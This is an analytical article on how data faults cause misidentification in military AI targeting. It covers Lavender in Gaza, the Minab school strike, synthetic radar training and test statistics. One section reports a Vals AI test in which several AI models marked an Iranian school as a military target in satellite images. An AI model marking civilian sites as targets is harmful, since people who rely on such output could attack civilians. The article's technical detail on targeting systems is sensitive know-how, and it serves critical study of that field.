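A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. This is a systematic labelling error if the aim is to find fighters. The classifier learns to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of membership, and then marks other people with similar patterns. Officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, as well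 as people who shared a militant's name or used a phone he had once owned.

War could also change how well these signs identify militants. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and gives frequent changes of phone and address as examples of useful features. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of militants and 5% of civilians change phones often. Changing phones often would then multiply the odds that someone is a militant by eight. If bombing and displacement made 60% of both groups change phones often, the feature would no longer help distinguish them, but a model trained on peacetime records would still multiply the odds by eight.

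### What the 10% error rate measured

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged 90% to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked.

The figure measures precision. Across Gaza's 2.3 million people, 3,700 mistakes would be a false positive rate of about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% that would have flagged 99,000 phones in Pakistan. The difference in precision comes from the base rate, since militants were far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

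A random sample of 300 would estimate the error rate to within 3 or 4 percentage points, so sampling error is a smaller concern than changes in the threshold. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 90% of the first 20,000 people were correctly identified, and a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom 70% were correctly identified. The number of mistakes would rise from 2,000 to 7,100, and the error rate from 10% to 19%.

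The checkers also needed a definition of a correct answer. +972 Magazine describes the sample as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, a narrower group than everyone affiliated with Hamas. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 marked people, 700 might be fighters, 150 police or civil defence workers, 50 former fighters, and 100 people with no connection to Hamas.

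| What counts as a correct answer | Number correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any tie to Hamas, past or present | 900 | 10% |
| Any current role under Hamas | 850 | 15% |
| Current member of the military wing | 700 | 30% |

The sample may have missed another kind of error. The same officer said most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. In such a case, the file can describe a real militant while someone else has the phone.

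Officers said the only remaining check on junior targets before a strike was to confirm that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. This check would catch the error if a target had passed his phone to his wife, but not if he had passed it to his brother.

### The military's denial and Human Rights Watch's account

The IDF (2024), Israel's military, calls these claims false in a statement it last updated in October 2026. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It says that analysts may not identify a target from the database alone and must establish that the person belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or is taking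 a direct part in hostilities. An authorised officer must approve that finding, and a commander decides on the strike.

Under that definition, a civil defence worker who takes no part in fighting is not a target. The dispute is therefore partly about whether soldiers followed the rules in the first weeks of the war, which a description of the rules can't settle. The statement also gives no information about training examples, ratings or error rates.

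Human Rights Watch (2024) based its technical account on a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch identified its method as positive-unlabelled learning. The tool he described seems to be more than a database, but Human Rights Watch notes that it could be Lavender or another system built on the same technology.

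It also argues that the method relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so many records are unconfirmed. That is too harsh on the method, which can give correct probabilities when the known examples are a fair sample and correctly labelled. The criticism is stronger against the method's use in Gaza, where there is reason to doubt both conditions. Human Rights Watch points to Israel's broad definitions of terrorism as a possible source of wrong labels. The military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank under those definitions, but nobody has shown that Lavender's developers used them.

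The officers' account has weaknesses too. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders have not examined the software. One said mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, while others said automatic use was approved about two weeks in. The number of people who died because of a Lavender rating is therefore unknown, and 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked. But senior figures in the military were already arguing about the quality of AI-produced intelligence years before October 2023, according to an investigation in the NZ Herald.

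### Membership is not visible

A better photograph could reveal that an annotator has mislabeled a T-72 tank as a truck, but membership of an armed group isn't visible in the same way. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group without taking a salary, or if he used to belong but has left. Two analysts with the same complete file could answer differently, so a model trained on their labels learns their definition of an operative.

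Older assumptions can enter the labels in the same way. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on armed forces that assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. If analysts label people on that assumption, age, sex and address become good predictors of the label, and a test against the same analysts' labels will show high accuracy.

A drone can often film a vehicle destroyed in a strike, but a dead man's body seldom shows whether he belonged to an armed group, so someone has to investigate. IEMed (2025), a survey of Israel's military AI, lists a lack of assessments after operations among critics' concerns. Without these assessments, a misidentified person can remain recorded as a correct identification. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 known members, 10% of them wrongly labelled, and the army adds 5,000 people the system marked, 20% of them wrongly. The next version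 then trains on 6,000 examples, of which 1,100, or about 18%, are wrongly labelled.

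## Out-of-date target records: the strike on the school in Minab

A wrong database entry can lead to a strike even if it is never used to train a model. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. This account comes from officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg in September 2026, and The New Indian Express summarises it in detail.

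### How the record went out of date

The school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Military Times cites, shows that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had separate entrances, a playground and sports markings visible from above. It also had a website and social media accounts, and 403 children attended it, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

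An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary finding that Futurism relays from the New York Times.

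The New York Times also reported that the pictures used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall was already standing by Amnesty's dates. The age of the pictures alone therefore can't explain the mistake, because someone could have seen the wall in them, as the analyst apparently did at about the same time.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a harsher account from CNN's sources than that of the lost note. Officials said that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Both accounts may be true, since a commander could have known that many entries were old without seeing the note about this one.

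### Why later checks missed it

Diplomatic negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, which left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The school's entry still passed through review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that the site was military stayed high.

Several reviews offer much less protection if they all rely on the same database entry. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing that a site is civilian. If they check independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they all accept the entry's incorrect description and check only whether striking that kind of building would be lawful and practical, they will miss it every time.

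Central Command also had a team to examine the risk to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and no member of the team reviewed the site. At ten minutes per site, one person would need 167 hours, or almost seven days without a break, to review 1,000 sites. Ten people could finish in about 17 hours each.

American doctrine includes a further, optional step, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed targets before the war. It is unclear whether anyone vetted this one, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

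### How many people died

Early death counts were the highest. In March, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN communication in July repeated that figure as information received rather than a final count.

Minab's prosecutor later gave a breakdown of 156 dead, according to *Do not forget Minab* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. ABC Color divides the same total into 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Amnesty's count of 156 rests on Iranian data that nobody could verify independently, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children,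 according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). ABC Color's figure of 120 covers only pupils, so other children may account for the difference from the UN's 123.

The later figures agree closely, and the best available estimate is a total of 156 or 157. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

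### What the Pentagon has not released

By 27 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the strike. An initial inquiry had concluded by early March that US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

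A general from outside Central Command led a fuller investigation and submitted findings in April. By early July, military leaders had not ordered the usual follow-up, in which analysts review all available intelligence about a strike. One of CNN's sources said this follow-up could not run alongside the independent investigation. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times.

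The published accounts of the inquiry therefore rely on anonymous officials. They leave out details that matter for judging the software, such as what Maven displayed about the site and whether anyone ran a recognition model on a recent picture of it.

### Why retraining would not have corrected it

The public evidence indicates that an out-of-date target record led to the strike on the school. Nobody has shown that a recognition model mistook the school for a military building, or that any model's training data were at fault. The New York Times reported in March that the military was investigating whether AI models had contributed, so the unpublished report could change this conclusion.

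Retraining a recognition model does not change the database. The entry would still have listed the site as an IRGC facility, and officers would still have taken coordinates from it. A better model could have helped only if someone had run it on a recent image, compared the result with the entry, and treated a mismatch as a reason to stop.

Even then, planners could have trusted the record too much for the picture to change their minds. Suppose they believe that 99% of entries like this one are correct, so the odds that the site is military are 99 to 1. A model then finds sports markings in a new picture, a finding 20 times as likely at a school as at a military building. The odds fall to 99 to 20, so the site still appears to have an 83% chance of being military. If retraining the model raised that ratio from 20 to 50, the chance would still be 66%.

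Now suppose the planners know that only 80% of entries are still correct after ten years without an update. The odds start at 4 to 1, and the original model's finding changes them to 4 to 20, or a 17% chance that the site is military. In this example, knowing how old the entry is does far more than improving the model. (The 80% is invented, and no public figure exists for the real database.)

An out-of-date record can also introduce errors into training data if annotators rely on it for their labels, but no published account suggests that this happened before the strike.

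### The dispute over AI's part

On 18 March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said that the compound was probably a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, and came from a list that the United States had built up over decades. In their view, people had missed the changes in the pictures or failed to add the school to the database. Albergotti adds that Maven mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, so it was not needed to find this one.

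Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also blamed people, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

Bloomberg's September account gives AI a larger part in what followed the error, though it doesn't dispute the error's origin. Its sources said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day, and that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on the system, expecting it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* also relays that Maven had cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

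Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. Palantir may be right about its duties, but that makes Bloomberg's account more worrying. If staff thought Maven was checking the records and Palantir did not consider that its job, each could have left the check to the other.

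In March, outside experts also considered whether software had introduced an error. One said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that AI models occasionally swap digits or produce false information. Such an error could send a missile to the wrong coordinates. But the records reportedly listed the school itself as an IRGC facility, so the known facts can be explained without a second error. Another expert, Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, said that an AI error was possible but hard to establish without knowing what intelligence the system had received.

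The former officials are therefore probably right about where the error began, and Bloomberg's sources may be right about why it wasn't corrected. It is unclear from the public evidence whether slower planning would have saved the school. Earlier reviews, done without the pressure of an imminent war, had also left the entry unchanged.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for rechecking planned targets before it authorises a strike.

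These changes address the right kind of fault. The Reuters news agency had found the school in Iranian business listings, so a simple comparison of the target list with public sources might have shown that the entry needed checking. A person familiar with the new tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but that account doesn't include how many false alarms the tools raised or how many outdated entries they missed.

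False alarms do less harm here than they do when a system is looking for things to attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian, and the software flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. It flags 8 civilian sites and 99 military ones. Only about 7% of the flagged sites are civilian, but each false alarm just means that an analyst rechecks a military site. At half an hour each, the 107 checks would take about 54 hours. The two civilian sites that the software misses are the greater danger, particularly if analysts assume that unflagged entries are proven correct.

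Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself. Unless someone updates an entry after it is flagged, the old classification stays in the database for the next planner to find.

### Would AI have noticed the school?

Albergotti claims that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than the present human-led process. He argues that a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have prevented the disaster. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, has since published an experiment that is relevant to his first claim.

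One of the three tests in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, used real satellite photographs of the school and the neighbouring military complex. The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025, before the strike and long after the wall went up. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers asked general-purpose AI models to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and sometimes asked for only three. They counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline.

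Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%). The table gives the results for plain requests. The figures for the other models come from *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu. The article also reports that one of the photographs shows a playground.

| Model | Trials in which it marked the school |
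|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 0% |

These results suggest that a capable model won't necessarily identify a school in a recent picture. The request included no outdated record that could have caused the models' errors.

Asking a model to identify military targets makes an error more likely, because the request implies that the picture contains targets. Similarly, a classifier with a fixed list of names has to choose one of them. The model can ignore the implication, but only by going against the request. A different task would be to give the model the old entry and ask whether it is still correct, with "civilian" and "can't tell" among the possible answers.

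Asking for exactly three targets can raise or lower the rate at which models mark the school. Suppose a picture shows eight buildings, and a model rates only two of them, neither of them the school, as clearly military. It must then choose its third target from the other six. If it picks at random, it will mark the school one time in six. If it picks the largest building left and that is the school, it will mark the school every time. A model that rates all eight buildings as military would mark the school without the limit, but with only three choices it leaves the school out whenever it ranks three others higher. The 69% figure doesn't show how much of the rate comes from such requests.

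The scoring method may also matter, because a model that drew one large box around the whole complex could cover the school without identifying it as a separate target. The box would still be dangerous if someone used it to plan a strike, but this is a different error from mistaking a playground for a parade ground.

OpenAI's models may also have scored zero without recognising the school, because a model that refuses to mark any targets gets the same score. In Vals's drone scenes, GPT-6 Astra marked a target in only 6% of its answers to plain requests. The same problem affects comparisons between versions of Claude. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its answers about satellite pictures, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Opus 4.5 can't have marked the school often, because it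 rarely marked anything.

With 32 trials, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 51% to 82% for Opus 5.5. The trials all concern one school, so the result isn't an error rate for schools in general. Vals states that it didn't specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or performance in real American military workflows. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) adds that the models were not asked to decide whether to launch strikes. The experiment can't show whether Claude, which Maven reportedly included in February, had any role in the real strike.

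The task was to read pictures, not to search the web for what stood at the coordinates, so it leaves the second half of Albergotti's argument untested. An AI system that searched the web might well have found the school's website. To find out whether such a system would be useful, a tester would have to give it many sites, some still military and some converted to civilian use, and count how many outdated entries it caught and how many correct ones it questioned.

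Jaff and Ozerov also warn that people could use general-purpose models to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train smaller targeting systems on those labels, including wrong ones, such as a school marked as a target.

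## Reducing data failures: collection, synthetic data, testing and limits on use

An army can reduce misidentifications by collecting better training examples, generating synthetic ones, testing more, or limiting what the system may do. Each remedy helps with only some faults. None corrects an out-of-date target record like the one behind the strike in Minab, because someone has to update the database.

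| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield footage | Missing targets and unfamiliar conditions | Absent civilian objects, wrong labels, later changes in the war |
| Synthetic pictures | Gaps for rare vehicles, views and coverings | Whatever the simulator or image model gets wrong |
| Testing | Use of systems with known weaknesses | Weaknesses in conditions nobody tested |
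| Use only in tested conditions | Errors from a known change of setting | Changes that nobody notices |
| Human confirmation | Mistakes a person can see | Faults in data the person also relies on |

### Footage from the battlefield

Ukraine now lets other countries train models on its Avengers collection of 5 million annotated frames. The defence minister offered access to allies in March 2026 (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*), and Britain became the first foreign partner in August. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform.

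The footage Ukraine gives its allies shows tanks in winter and trucks at night, and some of it comes from thermal cameras, according to Fakti's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. American algorithms lacked such images in 2022, when they could not pick out tanks in snow. Few armies could collect them in peacetime. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, write that people with combat experience label the footage, which should reduce confusion between similar vehicles. Their experience won't help with objects that nobody can identify from the video.

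The collection may do less to protect civilians. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists many kinds of military target but no civilian objects. According to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, the first step in training a weapon is to decide what it will destroy and gather thousands of pictures of that target. A developer who does this has no reason to look for pictures of civilian objects such as tractors. Any tractors that appear in the frames count as background, which helps a little, but combat drones probably film few working farms.

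Ukraine removes identifying details from its data, releases the data after a delay and does not let companies download them. These rules protect soldiers, but they also reduce accuracy. The delay makes the examples older, and Steckler and Winter-Levy warn that battlefield data lose value as a conflict changes. Companies that can't open the videos freely will also find it harder to spot wrong labels, so the ministry probably has to do most of the checking.

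The head of one company that trained a model on the platform says the model's rate of false signals in training was below 5%. This could mean that fewer than 5% of the model's detections were wrong, which would put its precision above 95%. It could also mean that the model flagged fewer than 5% of the things that were not targets. In that case its precision could be very low, since a rate of 5% gave a precision of only 15% on the imaginary road where 1% of vehicles were military. Either way, a result from training doesn't show how the model performs on new footage.

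### Simulated pictures

Engineers may be able to simulate a vehicle that the enemy has kept hidden from cameras. A radar simulator needs a 3D model of the vehicle, a description of its materials and the settings of the radar. It can produce pictures from every angle and label them automatically, which avoids annotators' mistakes. But simulations simplify the world, so a network trained on them faces a distribution shift as soon as it receives a real picture.

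An experiment from 2022 shows how large that shift can be. The year before, Inkawhich and colleagues had trained networks only on simulated radar pictures and correctly identified up to 91% of real vehicles. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) argued that the test had been far too favourable. The simulations used 3D models of the very vehicles in the real pictures, refined with notes and photographs from the day those pictures were taken. Each real picture had also been aligned so that the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the matching simulation, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. When Camus and colleagues removed this alignment and added other individual vehicles of two of the types, the best score fell to 49%.

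The researchers then made their own training pictures with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry, using 3D models from the internet. The models had the kinds of errors that an army's models of enemy vehicles might have. The bulldozer was 25 centimetres too wide and had its blade raised, and the simulator treated a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal. On real pictures from MSTAR, the collection of ten vehicle types, the best of the earlier methods scored 27%, or 54% when training included random shifts in the vehicle's position.

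To improve the results, the researchers used domain randomisation, which meant varying features the simulator might have got wrong. In each round of training, the program randomly changed the radar's resolution, the noise, the ground and the vehicle's position, and removed half of the brightest reflections. They combined this with adversarial training, which adds to each picture the small change that would raise the network's loss most. The table shows the results as each technique is added.

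| Training on simulated pictures | Accuracy on real pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19–24% |
| Plus random shifts of position | 26–43% |
| Plus random ground, noise, resolution and reflections | 50% |
| Plus adversarial training | 67% |
| Plus a larger network | 73% |
| Plus averaging over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each picture | 75% |

The ranges in the first two rows depend on how bright the researchers made the simulated ground. The final 75% is an average across vehicle types, with scores from 96% for a self-propelled gun to 48% for a scout car. The only truck scored 66%.

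Camus and colleagues also tested ordinary networks trained on real pictures of a single T-72 tank. These scored 93% on new pictures of that tank but 72% on other T-72s. The networks trained on simulations scored 77% on T-72s, so a simulation may be more useful than real pictures of one captured vehicle. But the comparison is uneven because only the simulation-trained networks used randomisation, adversarial training and averaging.

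Networks that later scored about 20% on real pictures had learned the simulated ones normally, so nothing during training revealed the problem. A developer therefore needs some real pictures to check whether a simulation is good enough, but has none of a vehicle the enemy has kept hidden.

These results are old, and 75% was not the upper limit. In September 2026, the Dutch experiment with artificial camouflage recovered 13 of the 30 points that a detector had lost to real camouflage, although the poorer imitations sometimes lowered its score. Steckler and Winter-Levy judged in April 2026 that synthetic data could not yet replace real data but were improving rapidly. Armies might benefit more from simulating ambulances, harvesters and water trucks than another tank, because developers can measure and photograph civilian vehicles to check the results.

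### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials. Its true error rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can get through a short test by luck. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without an error. One error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% with one error allowed takes about 475 trials. On the imaginary road, a precision of 90% required a false positive rate of 0.1%, and showing that rate would take 3,000 trials on civilian vehicles without an error.

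Those figures apply to one set of conditions. Ten vehicle types, five kinds of weather, four kinds of cover and three views make 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 600 combinations. Testing each one separately, at 300 trials each, takes 180,000 trials. A team that ran 100 a day would need almost five years, and the enemy would have changed its vehicles and camouflage nets by then.

Pooling results makes testing feasible but supports a weaker claim. Suppose the team runs 3,000 trials, five for each combination, and the system makes no errors.

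| Claim about the error rate | Clean trials behind it | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everything | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Each view, averaged over the rest | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Each kind of cover | 750 | 0.4% |
| Each kind of weather | 600 | 0.5% |
| Each vehicle type | 300 | 1% |
| Each single combination | 5 | 45% |

A system might perform very well on average for T-72s and on average in snow, yet still miss nearly half of the T-72s that are under netting in snow and seen from above. A commander can rely on a score pooled across conditions if the mix of conditions in use will match the mix in the test. Pooling is also reasonable when there is a physical reason to expect no difference between conditions, as with radar images taken by day and by night, and a smaller test confirms it.

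It is much riskier to pool across vehicle types, or to test one tank and draw conclusions about every tank of that type. In the experiments by Camus and colleagues, both differences exceeded 20 percentage points. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, similarly argue that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, partly because developers keep adjusting it until it does well where they test it.

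Adjusting a system and retesting it until it passes can also make the result misleading. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a company tests 20 versions with that same error rate, each on 300 new trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

Ten frames of the same truck count as fewer than ten independent trials, so even a collection of 5 million frames may not provide 180,000 independent trials. If each vehicle appears in *m* frames and the results for those frames have a correlation of ρ, then *n* frames are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent trials. With ten frames of each of 30 trucks and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 55 trials. Even if the system made no errors in them, they would show only that its error rate is below about 5%.

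### Failures that no test includes

These calculations hold only if testers have thought of all the relevant conditions, which Holland Michel argued in 2021 is impossible in war. To perform as designed, an autonomous system needs sensor input that is complete, accurate and similar to the data used to develop and test it. Because conflict is harsh and changeable, and the enemy tries to spoil the input, some of it will always fall outside what the developers covered. He told UNIDIR that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous ones fail in ways that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

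When testing reveals a weakness in a targeting system, soldiers who know of it can watch for it. Popular Science describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which a targeting algorithm marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets. If no test has revealed such a weakness, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after an attack.

The claim that failures are inevitable is well supported. A flaw that affects one vehicle in a thousand has a 74% chance of causing no errors in 300 trials, but it will cause about 100 errors once the system has checked 100,000 vehicles. The claim that failures are unforeseeable is only partly true, since some look that way only because nobody checked for them. Nobody could have listed every trick that the Marines used to approach Scharre's robot, but anyone who had searched the American training data for snow could have predicted trouble in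 a Ukrainian winter.

The argument also doesn't show how often autonomous systems will fail. A commander could accept all of it and still prefer an autonomous system if people fail more often.

### The comparison with human error

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) describes an analysis of over 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm in some incidents, but the vast majority resulted from human error. People either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. Those who mistook civilians for combatants had often linked intelligence to the wrong place or person, or read hostile intent into ordinary behaviour.

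A collection of incidents in which human error caused most of the harm is strong evidence against assuming that human targeting is safe. It can't show that software would be safer, because it doesn't count the decisions that people got right. If 2,000 incidents came from 100,000 decisions, people erred 2% of the time, but if they came from 20,000, people erred 10% of the time. The large share of harm from human error is also unsurprising, because humans ran the operations.

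The kinds of error matter more than the total number. A program that watches for signs of civilians could catch signs that people overlook. It could also compare coordinates with a no-strike list without the mistakes that people make when tired. Devitt and colleagues describe the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and several attacks by the Saudi-led coalition on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists, so a reliable automatic check might have stopped the attacks.

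Recognition software is less helpful when intelligence identifies the wrong person, because the software would rely on the same intelligence. Its ability to detect intent in an image is limited by its training labels. Like a pilot, it can also miss emblems, because an infrared sensor may not show coloured markings.

Comparing average error rates leaves out how errors cluster. Suppose analysts make 1,000 identifications a day and get 2% wrong, or 20 a day. A program with the same workload makes errors only when it snows, one day in 50, but then gets half its identifications wrong. Over 50 days the program makes 500 errors, an average of 1%, while the analysts make 1,000. But all 500 come on a single day, perhaps before anyone notices the problem. However, one correction to the program can prevent them all from recurring, whereas retraining a large staff takes years.

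The fairest test would give the same scenes to analysts working alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software, then count each kind of error. The 2,000 incidents show which situations that test should include, but they can't replace it.

### Proposed limits on use

One proposal is to use a system only in conditions in which it has passed tests. This rule would have kept algorithms trained in the desert from being used in snow until someone had retrained them. It is hard to enforce during a battle, because fog can arrive within an hour, and an enemy who learns that a weapon isn't approved for use in smoke will make smoke. Systems that can label an object "unknown" may detect some of these changes, but not a change in what a familiar object signifies, such as when an army starts moving its troops in white vans.

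Simmons-Edler and colleagues want stricter oversight to depend on what a system does, not whether it is called autonomous. Their rules would cover any system that needs machine learning to work, carries risks such as misidentification in unfamiliar settings, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. That would include Maven. This approach seems better, since a definition limited to "full autonomy" leaves out most systems armies use now.

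The legal scholar Joshua Hughes concludes that weapons that choose targets without a person should not use deep learning (training networks with many layers) to recognise targets unless the resulting algorithms can understand the context of a decision and people can understand how the algorithms reach it. Otherwise, a program may appear to work as intended when it doesn't, and commanders and weapons reviewers can't properly carry out their legal duties. Hughes accepts that such algorithms could be lawful in some very narrow circumstances.

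Explanations would help reviewers spot a network that recognised tanks by the ground around them and reject it before anyone used it. But an explanation can't restore detail that smoke has removed, and it can be clear and accurate even when the system's decision was based on a false record. The requirement to understand context is harder to apply, because Hughes's conclusion sets no test for it. Without an agreed test, manufacturers and critics could not settle whether a system met the requirement.

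The main objection to both a ban and compulsory human confirmation is that jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a weapon that has to wait for approval is then useless. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that this vulnerability accounts for most failed drone missions. Britain is asking companies for technology that keeps working when communications are degraded. Fakti, relaying a New York Times report, says that Russia and Ukraine have both used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones, although most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target.

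Ukraine's ministry describes two ways of using models trained on Avengers. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In the other, the drone enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts. The first keeps most of the benefit against jamming and leaves identification to a person, though the drone must still avoid switching to a different vehicle on the way. The second removes the person from identification, where most faults in training data cause harm. The case for Hughes's bar is strongest for this second use, at least wherever civilians may be present.

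### When the person sees the same faulty data

How much human confirmation helps depends on the source of the error. A person who grew up around farms can recognise a harvester that was missing from the training data, because their knowledge comes from elsewhere. If smoke hides the vehicle, a person looking at the same picture can't see the hidden detail either. If an old report lists a yard as a military depot, a person who trusts the report will accept an identification based on it.

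Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 civilian vehicles as targets, 40 because its training data lacked similar vehicles, 40 because of smoke and 20 because of an old report. The table shows how many an operator might reject using only the system's own data, and how many they might reject if they also had a second sensor and an up-to-date list of civilian sites.

| Cause of the error | Wrong flags | Rejected with the same data | Rejected with separate sources |
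|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from training data | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Hidden by smoke | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Old report | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 72 |

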